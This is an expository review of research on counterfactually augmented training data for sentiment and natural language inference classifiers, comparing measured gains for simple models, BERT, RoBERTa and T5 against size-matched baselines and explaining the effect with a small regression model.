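# Does counterfactual data augmentation still help large pretrained language models?

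## What counterfactually augmented text is and what it was meant to fix

Counterfactual data augmentation is a way of preparing training data for programs that classify text. Someone takes a text with a known label, edits it just enough that a different label becomes correct, and adds the edited version to the training set alongside the original. The original is called the seed example, and a training set of seeds and their edited versions is called counterfactually augmented data (CAD). The edited version is "counterfactual" because it shows how the text might read if its label were different.

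The method targets spurious cues, which are features of the text that predict the label in the training data but do not make the label correct. The standard example comes from sentiment analysis, where a classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) found that simple classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews treat the word "horror" as strong evidence of a negative review. The word is more common in negative reviews in that collection, but it names a genre, and someone who calls a film a superb piece of horror liked it. A classifier that relies on the word will get some positive reviews of horror films wrong, and the word is no help with reviews of kitchen appliances.

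Natural language inference (NLI), the other task in most of this research, has the same problem. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it might or might not be. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. The hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and the correct label is contradiction. A classifier can reach that answer without the premise, because the people who wrote these hypotheses often used a negation when they needed a false sentence. Gururangan and colleagues trained a basic word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the test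 pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

### The datasets

Four datasets recur in this research. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which most papers call IMDb, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. According to the release notes, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a review is negative if its author gave the film 4 out of 10 or less and positive if they gave it 7 or more, so reviews with scores in between are left out. No film appears in both the training and test sets.

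The bamboo-stick pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed paid writers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, 550,152 of them for training. The premises are nearly all short descriptions of visible scenes.

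Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept this procedure but took their premises from ten genres, including government reports, telephone conversations and fiction. Their dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 433,000 pairs, and its training set covers only five of the ten genres. Researchers who train on SNLI often use MNLI as an out-of-domain test, meaning a test of the same task on text from a source not represented in the training data.

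HANS serves a different purpose, which is to test for a specific shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. That shortcut fails when the premise is "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctors". They wrote sentence templates for this shortcut and for two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. Each of the three has five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template and 30,000 in total. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall and zero on the half where the shortcut fails.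 That half is a challenge set, meaning a test built so that a known spurious cue points to the wrong label.

The cues come partly from the instructions given to writers and partly from imbalance in the data. The SNLI guidelines used a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the sample true sentence, and "outdoors" became one of the words most typical of entailment. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the writers. As for imbalance, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The imbalance is even greater for negation. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports a training split of 206,175 MNLI pairs, of which only 1,521 combine a negation word with the label entailment. Training examples like these, in which cue and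 label disagree, are called minority examples.

None of these pairs is mislabelled, so deleting the ones that contain the cues does not work well. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. They suggest balancing the cues across the labels. CAD is one way to do that, and its advantage is that nobody needs to list the cues beforehand.

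### How the first large set came about

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton recruited editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%.

For the film reviews, the researchers excluded the longest 20%, drew 2,500 of the remaining training reviews, half of them positive, and gave each to two editors. The editors had to revise the text so that it deserved the opposite label, stayed coherent and contained no unnecessary changes. Over four weeks the researchers inspected every revision by hand and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the others, the researchers kept one revision, chosen at random, and divided the resulting pairs of original and revised reviews into 1,707 for training, 245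 for validation and 488 for testing.

Some edits are very small. One editor changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put quotation marks around "realistic" to make praise sarcastic. But two editors given the same review seldom made the same changes. On average, both editors altered 25.5% of the word positions that either one altered, and this overlap fell from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. So a review usually has no single minimal edit, and the contents of the training set depend on the editors' habits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes the ideal edit as one that changes all the features that make the label correct and leaves the spurious ones alone. Editors who rely on a few simple patterns will change only some of the features that matter.

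The inference data took more work because each pair has two sentences to edit and two other possible labels. The researchers drew 1,750 training pairs, 250 validation pairs and 500 test pairs from SNLI. In one task, editors rewrote only the hypothesis, once for each of the other two labels. In a separate task, they did the same with only the premise, so each original pair could yield four edited pairs. Given a premise about an older man with glasses, one editor changed the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. Another editor changed a premise about a woman cutting something with scissors so that she was reading something about scissors. The hypothesis that she uses a tool stayed the same, but its label changed from entailment to contradiction.

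Three further workers then judged the label of each new pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept a seed only if all four of its edits passed, which removed about 9% of the data. This left 6,664 new training pairs, half with a revised premise and half with a revised hypothesis. Adding the seeds brings the total to about 8,300 training pairs, a figure that recurs in later comparisons.

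In the pilot studies, editors spent roughly five minutes on a review and four on an inference sentence. They received $0.65 per revision, which works out to $7.80 an hour for reviews and $9.75 for inference. Checkers received $0.15 per verification. The whole collection cost $10,778.14. Of the 713 workers, 518 wrote edits that reached the final data.

### Why the pairing removes the cue

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) explains that an editor who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one has no reason to change the word "horror", so the word stays in the text when the label changes. Four invented reviews can show how this affects the correlation between the word and the label.

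| Seed example | Label | Edited version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| This horror film is dull. | negative | This horror film is gripping. | positive |
| The acting in this horror film is awful. | negative | The acting in this horror film is superb. | positive |
| A horror film with an excellent ending. | positive | A horror film with a feeble ending. | negative |
| A romance with a wonderful cast. | positive | A romance with a dreadful cast. | negative |

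Among the seeds, "horror" occurs in two negative reviews and one positive one. A classifier that answered "negative" whenever it found the word and "positive" otherwise would be right on three of the four. Once the edited versions are added, "horror" occurs in three negative and three positive reviews, and the same rule is right on four of eight, no better than chance. The words that carry the opinion remain predictive, since "dull", "awful", "feeble" and "dreadful" still occur only in negative reviews.

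The starting imbalance does not affect the result. If *m* negative and *n* positive seeds contain the cue, and every edit keeps the cue while flipping the label, the combined set has *m* + *n* of each. Both the seeds and the edits are needed for this balance. In the four edited reviews alone, "horror" appears in two positive reviews and one negative, the reverse of the imbalance in the originals. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found that simple classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised reviews gave heavy weight to irrelevant words like this. When the classifiers were trained on both, the words stopped predicting sentiment.

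This assumes that the editor leaves the cue in place, but sometimes the easiest edit removes it. In the example of the man with glasses, the edit removed "no" along with the contradiction label, so it doesn't provide a counterexample to the negation cue. Rewriting the premise avoids this problem. Each seed produces five pairs (the seed and its four edits), and three of them have the same hypothesis but different labels, so no word in the hypothesis can predict the label within those three. This guarantee doesn't extend to the two pairs with rewritten hypotheses.

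### Adding edited texts or replacing ordinary ones

Suppose a model trained on 1,707 reviews improves after the 1,707 edited ones join them. The edits may have removed a spurious cue. It is also possible that the model improved because it saw twice as many reviews, and then any other 1,707 would have done. The way to tell these apart is a size-matched baseline: the same model trained on as many ordinary examples as the augmented set contains. The augmentation gain is the score after training on CAD minus the score of this baseline on the same test. With *S* for the score on some fixed test,

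*S*(CAD) − *S*(seeds) = [*S*(CAD) − *S*(size-matched)] + [*S*(size-matched) − *S*(seeds)].

The left-hand side is the measured change in score from adding edits to a small seed set. The first bracket is the augmentation gain, and the second is the benefit of more data. With fewer than 2,000 seeds, that benefit is likely to be positive, so the left-hand side can be positive even when the augmentation gain is zero or negative. By Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's figures, BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 1.1 points higher on the original film reviews when trained with the edits than with the seeds alone, but 1.7 points lower than the size-matched baseline.

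Replacing ordinary texts with edited ones is the harder test because an edited text repeats most of its seed. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared the 8,300 augmented inference pairs with 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and the roughly 1,700 seeds. The augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the seeds alone. The benefit of editing has to outweigh this loss of variety before the augmented set shows any gain.

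Equal size is arguably the wrong standard if edits are cheaper to write than new texts. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, calculated what a fixed budget buys for yes/no questions about a passage. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edited one costs *r*, a group of *c* questions (one seed and its edits) costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, and a budget *b* buys *b* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) groups. They put the price of an edited question at $0.20 and of a new one at about $0.60, so *r* is a third. At that ratio, 1,500 units buy either 1,500 new questions or 750 groups of four (3,000 questions).

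Their experiments also show that the result depends on the comparison. Accuracy rose as they added edits to a fixed number of seed questions. When they instead fixed the total number of questions at about 3,700, the share of edits made no difference on two of their three tests. They found edits worthwhile if each cost at most 0.6 times as much as a new question. Huang and colleagues doubt that edits to inference examples are that cheap, and assume that a targeted edit takes a worker about as long as a new example. The Kaushik pilot took four minutes per sentence, which hardly suggests that edits are cheap. Comparing datasets of equal size therefore seems the fairest default for human-written edits, though the calculation would change if a program could write them for almost nothing.

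Even a well-measured augmentation gain doesn't show whether the model depends less on spurious cues, which is what CAD was meant to achieve. Showing that requires measuring cue reliance, the extent to which changing only the spurious cue changes the model's answer. For example, one could replace "horror" with "drama" in a review and check whether the predicted sentiment changes. A model trained with CAD may score higher on new text because the edited reviews add new words of praise and blame, while still treating "horror" as a sign of a negative review. It may also stop using the cue without scoring higher. In the ordinary IMDb test set, "horror" still goes with bad reviews, so a model that ignores the word loses some correct guesses. Its score may therefore stay the same or fall even if CAD has completely removed its reliance on the cue.

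## How the measured gain changed from simple classifiers to BERT and RoBERTa

The belief that CAD helps simple models most comes largely from a comparison by Kaushik and colleagues, who tried their edited film reviews on five kinds of classifier. Two of them, a support vector machine (SVM) and a Naive Bayes classifier, ignore word order and learn how strongly each word points to one label or the other. The third, a Bi-LSTM, is a small neural network that reads the words in order, forwards and backwards, and it learned what every word meant from the training reviews alone. The other two were pretrained, meaning they had already learned from a large amount of unlabelled text. ELMo supplies a vector for each word that depends on the sentence around it, and the researchers trained a small network on top of those vectors. BERT is an encoder, a pretrained model that turns a text into vectors from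 which a small added classifier predicts the label. The researchers fine-tuned the "base" version, which has about 110 million parameters, by continuing its training on the reviews.

The researchers trained each classifier twice, once on the augmented reviews and once on an equal number of ordinary ones, about 3,400. They then tested both versions on held-out film reviews, both original and revised, and on three other sources: Amazon reviews of goods such as beauty products and software, Twitter posts, and Yelp reviews. The table gives the augmentation gain in percentage points.

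| Test | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | −1.4 | +3.7 | +1.1 | +2.6 | −1.7 |
| Revised film reviews | +33.0 | +43.0 | +32.4 | +30.9 | +9.0 |
| Amazon | +2.4 | +15.7 | +16.8 | −0.7 | +5.1 |
| Twitter | +5.3 | +9.3 | +13.4 | +0.5 | +3.6 |
| Yelp | +5.8 | +12.1 | +8.2 | +5.2 | +4.1 |

The gain on the revised reviews falls from 33.0 points for the SVM to 9.0 for BERT. Most of that drop reflects BERT's higher baseline accuracy. After training on ordinary reviews, the SVM labelled 54.3% of the revised reviews correctly, little better than guessing. BERT labelled 86.1% correctly, so it could gain at most 13.9 points. CAD removed 72% of the SVM's baseline errors and 65% of BERT's, a much smaller difference than the one in points.

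Testing on the revised reviews also favours CAD. The same pool of editors, following the same instructions, wrote the revisions in both the training set and the test set, so only the augmented classifier was trained on text of that kind. BERT can tell edited reviews from unedited ones more often than chance. Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are a fairer test, because neither training set includes text from them. Averaged over the three, the gain is 12.8 points for the Bi-LSTM, 12.4 for Naive Bayes, 4.5 for the SVM, 4.3 for BERT and 1.7 for ELMo. BERT gained about as much as the SVM and more than ELMo, although ELMo was weaker than BERT on all five tests. On Amazon reviews, ELMo lost 0.7 points while BERT gained 5.1.

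Small differences in the table are unreliable. Kaushik and colleagues give one figure per cell, without error bars, and each of the two test sets has only 488 film reviews. BERT's loss of 1.7 points on the original reviews is about eight reviews. ELMo's results also look unstable. When the researchers doubled the number of ordinary reviews it was trained on, its accuracy on the revised ones fell from 66.7% to 61.1%, which is hard to explain except as noise or poor training.

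Which classifiers gain most also depends on how many original reviews accompany the edits. In another experiment, the researchers added the 1,707 revised reviews to about 19,000 original ones. The additions enlarge the training set by only 9%, though the comparison isn't strictly size-matched. Accuracy on revised reviews rose by 20.3 points for ELMo, 15.3 for the SVM, 11.5 for the Bi-LSTM, and 5.6 for both BERT and Naive Bayes. Naive Bayes had gained the most when half the training reviews were edits, but here it tied for the smallest gain, presumably because it works from word counts and 1,707 reviews cannot outweigh 19,000. BERT's accuracy on the original reviews stayed at 93.2%.

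Another experiment hints that pretrained models differ from the others. The researchers took the original training reviews, deleted every passage that an editor had changed, and trained the models on what remained. The SVM, Naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM labelled 58% to 60% of intact test reviews correctly. ELMo labelled 50.3% correctly and BERT 49.2%, no better than guessing. Perhaps the two pretrained models made less use of leftover cues such as "horror", or they may have learned badly from text with passages missing. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

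### BERT on natural language inference

BERT's smaller gain on film reviews does not appear on inference, which suggests it is not a general property of BERT. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, after three kinds of training.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis | All revised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
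| 8,300 augmented | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| About 500,000 ordinary | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

The gain over all revised pairs is 11.7 points, larger than BERT's 9.0-point gain on revised reviews, although the baseline here had far more errors to correct. Training on the augmented set also gave better results on these pairs than training on an ordinary set sixty times its size.

Nearly all of this gain comes from the pairs with a revised premise, where it is 20.0 points. On pairs with a revised hypothesis, the gain is 3.5 points, and training on the 500,000 ordinary pairs worked better than training on the augmented set. The revised premises are unusually hard for a classifier that ignores the premise. An original test pair and its two revised-premise versions have the same hypothesis but three different labels, so such a classifier gets exactly one of them right. If its accuracy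 on the original pairs is *a*, its accuracy on the revised-premise pairs must be (1 − *a*)/2.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on only the hypotheses from the full SNLI training set, and it labelled 69.0% of the original pairs correctly. The formula therefore predicts 15.5% accuracy on the revised premises, close to the 15.4% they measured. They also trained the same network on only the hypotheses from the augmented set. Its accuracy on the original pairs was 44.0%, compared with 60.2% when trained on an equal number of ordinary hypotheses and 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. So the edits removed much, but not all, of the information about the label in the hypotheses.

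BERT's 20-point gain on revised premises is therefore good evidence that CAD made its answers depend more on the premise. However, CAD lowered BERT's score on the original pairs by 4.3 points. Testing whether the change helps with sentences from other sources requires an out-of-domain dataset such as MNLI.

### BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, by Joshi and He, is the best-known comparison of BERT and RoBERTa trained on CAD. RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on much more text. Joshi and He fine-tuned each encoder five times on ordinary SNLI pairs and five times on CAD, then tested them on MNLI. With CAD instead of ordinary pairs, BERT's average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, while RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%.

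It is tempting to read this as a gain that turned into a loss, but BERT's half-point is too small to count as a gain. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 for BERT with ordinary pairs and 1.0 with CAD. For RoBERTa the two figures were 1.2 and 1.1. With five runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is

√((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/5),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two standard deviations. This comes to about 0.5 points for BERT, as large as the gain itself, and about 0.7 for RoBERTa, whose loss of 3.8 is five times that. What the experiment found is a change from no clear effect to a loss, which Joshi and He put down to RoBERTa's ability to learn from ordinary SNLI pairs most of what the edits would have taught it.

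With the same encoder, BERT's gain thus fell from 11.7 points on revised pairs to about nothing on MNLI. Part of the apparent decline usually reported, from a large gain for simple classifiers to a smaller one for BERT and a negative one for RoBERTa, therefore comes from a change of task and test. The large gains were measured on revised film reviews and the negative one on MNLI.

The amount of training data matters too. Joshi and He also trained RoBERTa on increasing numbers of augmented inference pairs and compared each set with an equal number of ordinary pairs. CAD gave better accuracy on MNLI only below about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, its accuracy levelled off and the ordinary pairs did better. Joshi and He repeated the comparison with BoolQ, the yes/no questions for which Khashabi and colleagues had collected edits, and tested on questions from another dataset. At about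 1,000 examples, CAD did roughly as well as the baseline, and adding more made the results worse.

RoBERTa can therefore gain or lose from edited inference pairs, depending on how many it gets. Comparing two encoders at one training size shows only one point on each encoder's curve. The full inference set of 8,300 pairs is well past the point where RoBERTa's curves cross. Joshi and He did not publish the corresponding curve for BERT, so their results don't show whether BERT would start to lose at a larger training size.

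Huang and colleagues had already tested the base version of RoBERTa on MNLI. Their baselines were five random samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs, and they trained the model 20 times on each dataset with varied settings. The augmented set worked better than the seed examples alone but no better than the ordinary samples. It again made little difference on most of their additional challenge items, but it did worse than even the seed examples on items with a negation added to the hypothesis.

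### A later repetition, and the trouble with baselines

Huang and colleagues found no advantage for RoBERTa where Joshi and He found a clear loss. Later experiments in *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) help to explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues proposed a new way of training on edited pairs, and for comparison they fine-tuned several encoders in the ordinary way, on CAD and on equal amounts of unedited text, averaging seven runs for inference and ten for sentiment. The next table compares their MNLI results with those of Joshi and He. Qiu and colleagues' figures are means over MNLI's two test halves, one drawn from the genres in the MNLI training set and the other from the remaining genres.

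| Encoder | Source | Ordinary pairs | Augmented pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Joshi and He | 59.7 | 60.2 | +0.5 |
| BERT | Qiu and colleagues | 58.4 | 59.7 | +1.3 |
| RoBERTa | Joshi and He | 73.8 | 70.0 | −3.8 |
| RoBERTa | Qiu and colleagues | 70.8 | 70.6 | −0.2 |

The two studies' augmented scores agree to within about half a point for both encoders. Their baseline scores, from ordinary pairs, differ more for RoBERTa, which reached 73.8% in one study and 70.8% in the other. The loss of 3.8 points may therefore be due as much to an unusually high baseline as to any harm from the edits.

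The choice of ordinary pairs alone can produce a difference of this size. In one of Joshi and He's smaller experiments, with 1,400 training pairs, a RoBERTa baseline scored 67.8% on edited test pairs with one sample of ordinary pairs, but averaged 64.9% over five samples. Results should vary less with larger training sets, but using five samples still strengthens Huang and colleagues' result. The safest reading of the three studies is that this amount of CAD does not help RoBERTa on MNLI. Only one of them found evidence that it hurts.

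Baselines are also a problem with film reviews, where they make the early results look too good. BERT's accuracy on the three outside sources was as follows.

| Test | Kaushik and colleagues: ordinary | Kaushik and colleagues: augmented | Qiu and colleagues: ordinary | Qiu and colleagues: augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
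| Yelp | 85.3 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 89.9 |

Again the augmented scores nearly match, differing by at most 1.3 points. The ordinary scores differ by 2.4 to 6.4 points, and with the stronger baseline BERT's gain disappears on Amazon, becomes a small loss on Yelp and shrinks by more than half on Twitter. The two groups may have drawn different samples of Amazon or Yelp reviews, but then the augmented scores should differ as well. Qiu and colleagues also tested on SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, where BERT gained 3.2 points. Across all four tests, BERT gained an average of 0.9 points and RoBERTa 0.5. On sentiment, then, the gain hardly declines from BERT to RoBERTa, because it was so small to begin with.

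Averages like these can hide large gains and losses. On challenge items built from MNLI to test word overlap, CAD raised BERT's accuracy by 4.0 points and RoBERTa's by 3.0. On items whose hypotheses end with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true", it lowered BERT's accuracy by 5.5 points and RoBERTa's by 6.7. RoBERTa's average over all five inference tests fell by 0.8 points, but it would have risen slightly without the items containing that phrase.

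### Does a stronger model gain less?

Some of the evidence fits the idea that stronger models gain less. Qiu and colleagues also tested a third encoder, a version of Sentence-BERT built on a compressed BERT. It had the lowest MNLI score of the three with ordinary pairs, 54.9%, and the largest gain, 2.4 points. BERT started at 58.4% and gained 1.3 points, and RoBERTa started at 70.8% and lost 0.2. But these are only three encoders, and the differences between their gains are not much larger than the variation between runs.

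*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports a steeper decline across a Bi-LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa. Training on CAD rather than the seeds alone raised average accuracy on reviews from outside sources by 7.8 points for the Bi-LSTM, 3.0 for BERT and 1.3 for RoBERTa. However, the CAD training set was larger, and a network without pretraining probably needs the extra reviews more, so this comparison cannot show how the augmentation gain itself changes.

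The same paper contains a counterexample to the idea that the gain falls as models get stronger. On inference, the Bi-LSTM scored 35.5% on MNLI after training on the seeds and 34.7% with CAD, while BERT rose by 9.2 points and RoBERTa by 3.1. MNLI has three labels, so a score of about 35% is close to guessing. A few thousand pairs were too few to teach the Bi-LSTM the task, so it had no partly learned skill for the edits to correct. If the gain does fall with strength, it can only do so among models that are able to learn the task.

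Researchers who did match the sizes describe the outcome differently. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, reported that CAD "cannot always outperform the same amount of unaugmented data". *Unlock the Potential*, a longer paper on the same training method, reports that CAD generally did better than equal amounts of original data, except with the Bi-LSTM on inference. Both papers present this comparison as a graph and discuss it in a few sentences, so neither is strong evidence.

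T5, a text-generating model whose base version scores about as high as RoBERTa on MNLI, is another awkward case. Qiu and colleagues trained it with an additional objective that pushes apart the model's internal representations of texts with different labels. Trained this way on 8,300 augmented pairs, it averaged 64.5% over the five outside inference tests, compared with 61.2% for 20,000 ordinary pairs. Most of the advantage came from the word-overlap items, where it scored 67.1% with CAD and 52.9% without. The advantage was only 1.5 and 0.2 points on the two halves of MNLI. Evidently, a model as strong as RoBERTa can still gain a lot when the test targets a cue that the edits happen to weaken, at least with a training objective designed for edited pairs.

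Even where the gain does decline, comparing BERT with RoBERTa cannot show why. Their base versions have the same number of layers and nearly the same number of parameters, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about the effect of model size. (Joshi and He do not state which version they used, but their scores are close to those that Qiu and colleagues obtained with the base versions.) The models differ in their pretraining, and their baseline scores also differ, by 12 to 14 points on MNLI. Two explanations predict the same accuracies. RoBERTa might gain less because more pretraining text has made it less reliant on the cues, or because ordinary SNLI pairs already teach it more of the task, regardless of how much it relies on the cues.

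The data are also narrow. Nearly all these inference results come from one set of edits to about 1,700 SNLI pairs, and nearly all the sentiment results come from one set of edits to 1,707 film reviews. BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, and Qiu and colleagues list the age and moderate size of their models as a limitation. These figures describe small encoders, so extending a trend from them to models thousands of times larger would be a guess.

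A proper test would take one family of models with the same pretraining text, fine-tune several sizes of it on label-changing edits and on equal amounts of ordinary text, and repeat each run. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the human-edited sets. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023) came closest in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*. They fine-tuned five sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, to answer questions from a supplied document. They use "counterfactual" in a different sense, for documents that a language model wrote to support a false answer, so that a model which answers from memory instead of reading the document gets the question wrong.

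Köksal and colleagues tested on six other question collections and scored each answer by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer. At every size, the models trained on false documents scored between 4.5% and 8.0% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on about four times as many ordinary questions. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 62.4 to 65.7. Training that model on an equal number of machine-written documents with true answers gave 63.6, so about 2.1 of the 3.3 points came from the false answers. The gain did not shrink as the models grew. But a larger model stores more facts, so the tendency to answer from memory probably grows with size. There is no similar reason to expect a larger model to rely more on the word "horror", so the result may not carry over to edits that target cues of that kind.

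## Why a better encoder has less to gain, and when edited data do harm

A small regression model suggests why the benefit of CAD might shrink as encoders improve. Kaushik and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The model reduces a text to two numbers. The causal feature, *x*₁, is the part of the meaning that determines the label, such as how strongly a reviewer praises a film. The spurious feature, *x*₂, might be the film's genre. Both depend partly on a common cause *z* that the classifier never observes. Production budgets, for instance, might affect both how good a film is and what genre it belongs to. In symbols,

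*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁, *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂, *y* = *ax*₁ + *u*ᵧ,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed coefficients and the *u* terms are independent random noise. The label *y* is a number here, like a star rating.

Least-squares regression finds the weights on *x*₁ and *x*₂ that best predict *y*. Given the exact value of *x*₁, it puts weight *a* on *x*₁ and zero on *x*₂. Genre correlates with the rating only through *z*, and it does not improve the prediction once *x*₁ is known.

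The result changes if the regression has only a noisy measurement of *x*₁. Genre then becomes useful, because it carries some information about *z* and therefore about the true *x*₁. Let the measurement noise have variance *s*, and set all the coefficients and other variances to 1. The measured *x*₁ has variance 2 + *s*, *x*₂ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Their covariances with *y* are 2 and 1. The standard formula for two-variable regression then gives

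weight on *x*₁ = 3/(3 + 2*s*), weight on *x*₂ = *s*/(3 + 2*s*).

| Noise variance *s* | Weight on the causal feature | Weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this model, an editor who rewrites a review gives *x*₁ a new value that does not depend on *z*. Genre is then unrelated to the label, so its weight falls to zero however noisy the measurement is. The right-hand column therefore shows how much spurious weight CAD can remove, which is a lot at *s* = 3, little at *s* = 0.3 and none at *s* = 0.

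CAD's reduction in prediction error shrinks even faster as the noise *s* falls. Suppose the test reviews come from a source where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are unrelated, and the edits leave the variance of *x*₁ unchanged. By the same formulas, CAD lowers the mean squared error by 0.24 at *s* = 3 and by 0.017, about a fourteenth as much, at *s* = 0.3.

### What the noise stands for

Applying this to pretraining requires interpreting measurement noise loosely, because a computer reads the words of a review without error. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of texts represents their content imperfectly, which has an effect like measurement noise. If so, a better-pretrained encoder has a smaller *s*, so it relies less on the cue after ordinary training and leaves less for CAD to correct. But they did not estimate *s* for any encoder, and they left the "surprisingly low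 susceptibility" of pretrained models to spurious associations for future work.

The interpretation also assumes that a better encoder improves only the measurement of *x*₁. If both features have measurement noise of variance *s*, the weight on *x*₂ becomes *s*/((1 + *s*)(3 + *s*)). This equals 0.125 at both *s* = 3 and *s* = 1, so an encoder that cut both variances from 3 to 1 would leave the weight on the cue unchanged. This hardly matters for the word "horror", which even a word-counting classifier detects perfectly, but it could matter for a subtler cue that only a good encoder can detect.

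A more basic limit concerns which comes first, the label or the text. Kaushik and colleagues also worked out an "anticausal" version, in which the label produces the feature. A reviewer's opinion *y* shapes the wording *x*₁, while some other attribute of the film produces the cue *x*₂, and a common cause links the opinion with that attribute. With every coefficient and variance again set to 1, the weights are

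weight on *x*₁ = 5/(8 + 3*s*), weight on *x*₂ = (1 + *s*)/(8 + 3*s*).

At *s* = 3 the spurious weight is 0.24, and at *s* = 0 it is still 0.125. People with the same opinion word it differently, so even a perfect reading of the words leaves some doubt about the opinion, which the cue helps to reduce. In this version, a better encoder reduces what CAD can remove, but never to zero.

The anticausal version seems to describe the main datasets better. Film reviewers had an opinion before they wrote, and SNLI's writers had a target label. Joshi and He chose an anticausal model for their analysis for much the same reason.

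There is also evidence that a classifier can rely on a cue it doesn't need. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) considers linear classifiers in a setting where a stable feature completely determines the label. Ordinary training still produced classifiers that depended more on the shortcut. The paper attributes this to the usual training method, which tends to maximize the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that linear networks trained with squared error also learn shortcuts, so the margin cannot be the only cause. An encoder that measures meaning better therefore makes relying on a cue less useful, but it doesn't guarantee that training will remove that reliance.

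### Replacing parts of the text with random words

If the passages that editors changed correspond to *x*₁ in the regression model, replacing them with random words should make a classifier rely more on cues and be less accurate on text from other sources. Replacing the unedited words instead should reduce that accuracy less, and might even raise it. Kaushik and colleagues tried both on the 1,707 original training reviews and tested the classifiers on intact reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, after they replaced none of the words, all of the edited passages, or all the other words.

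| Model | Words replaced in training | Original film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | None | 87.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| SVM | Edited passages | 76.7 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM | Unedited words | 78.0 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BERT | None | 87.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT | Edited passages | 69.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BERT | Unedited words | 71.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

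The SVM behaved as predicted. Without the edited passages, it did no better than guessing on the three outside sources. Removing the unedited words lowered its score by 9.8 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 to 3.9 points elsewhere, so what it had learned from those words was, on balance, hurting its performance outside film reviews.

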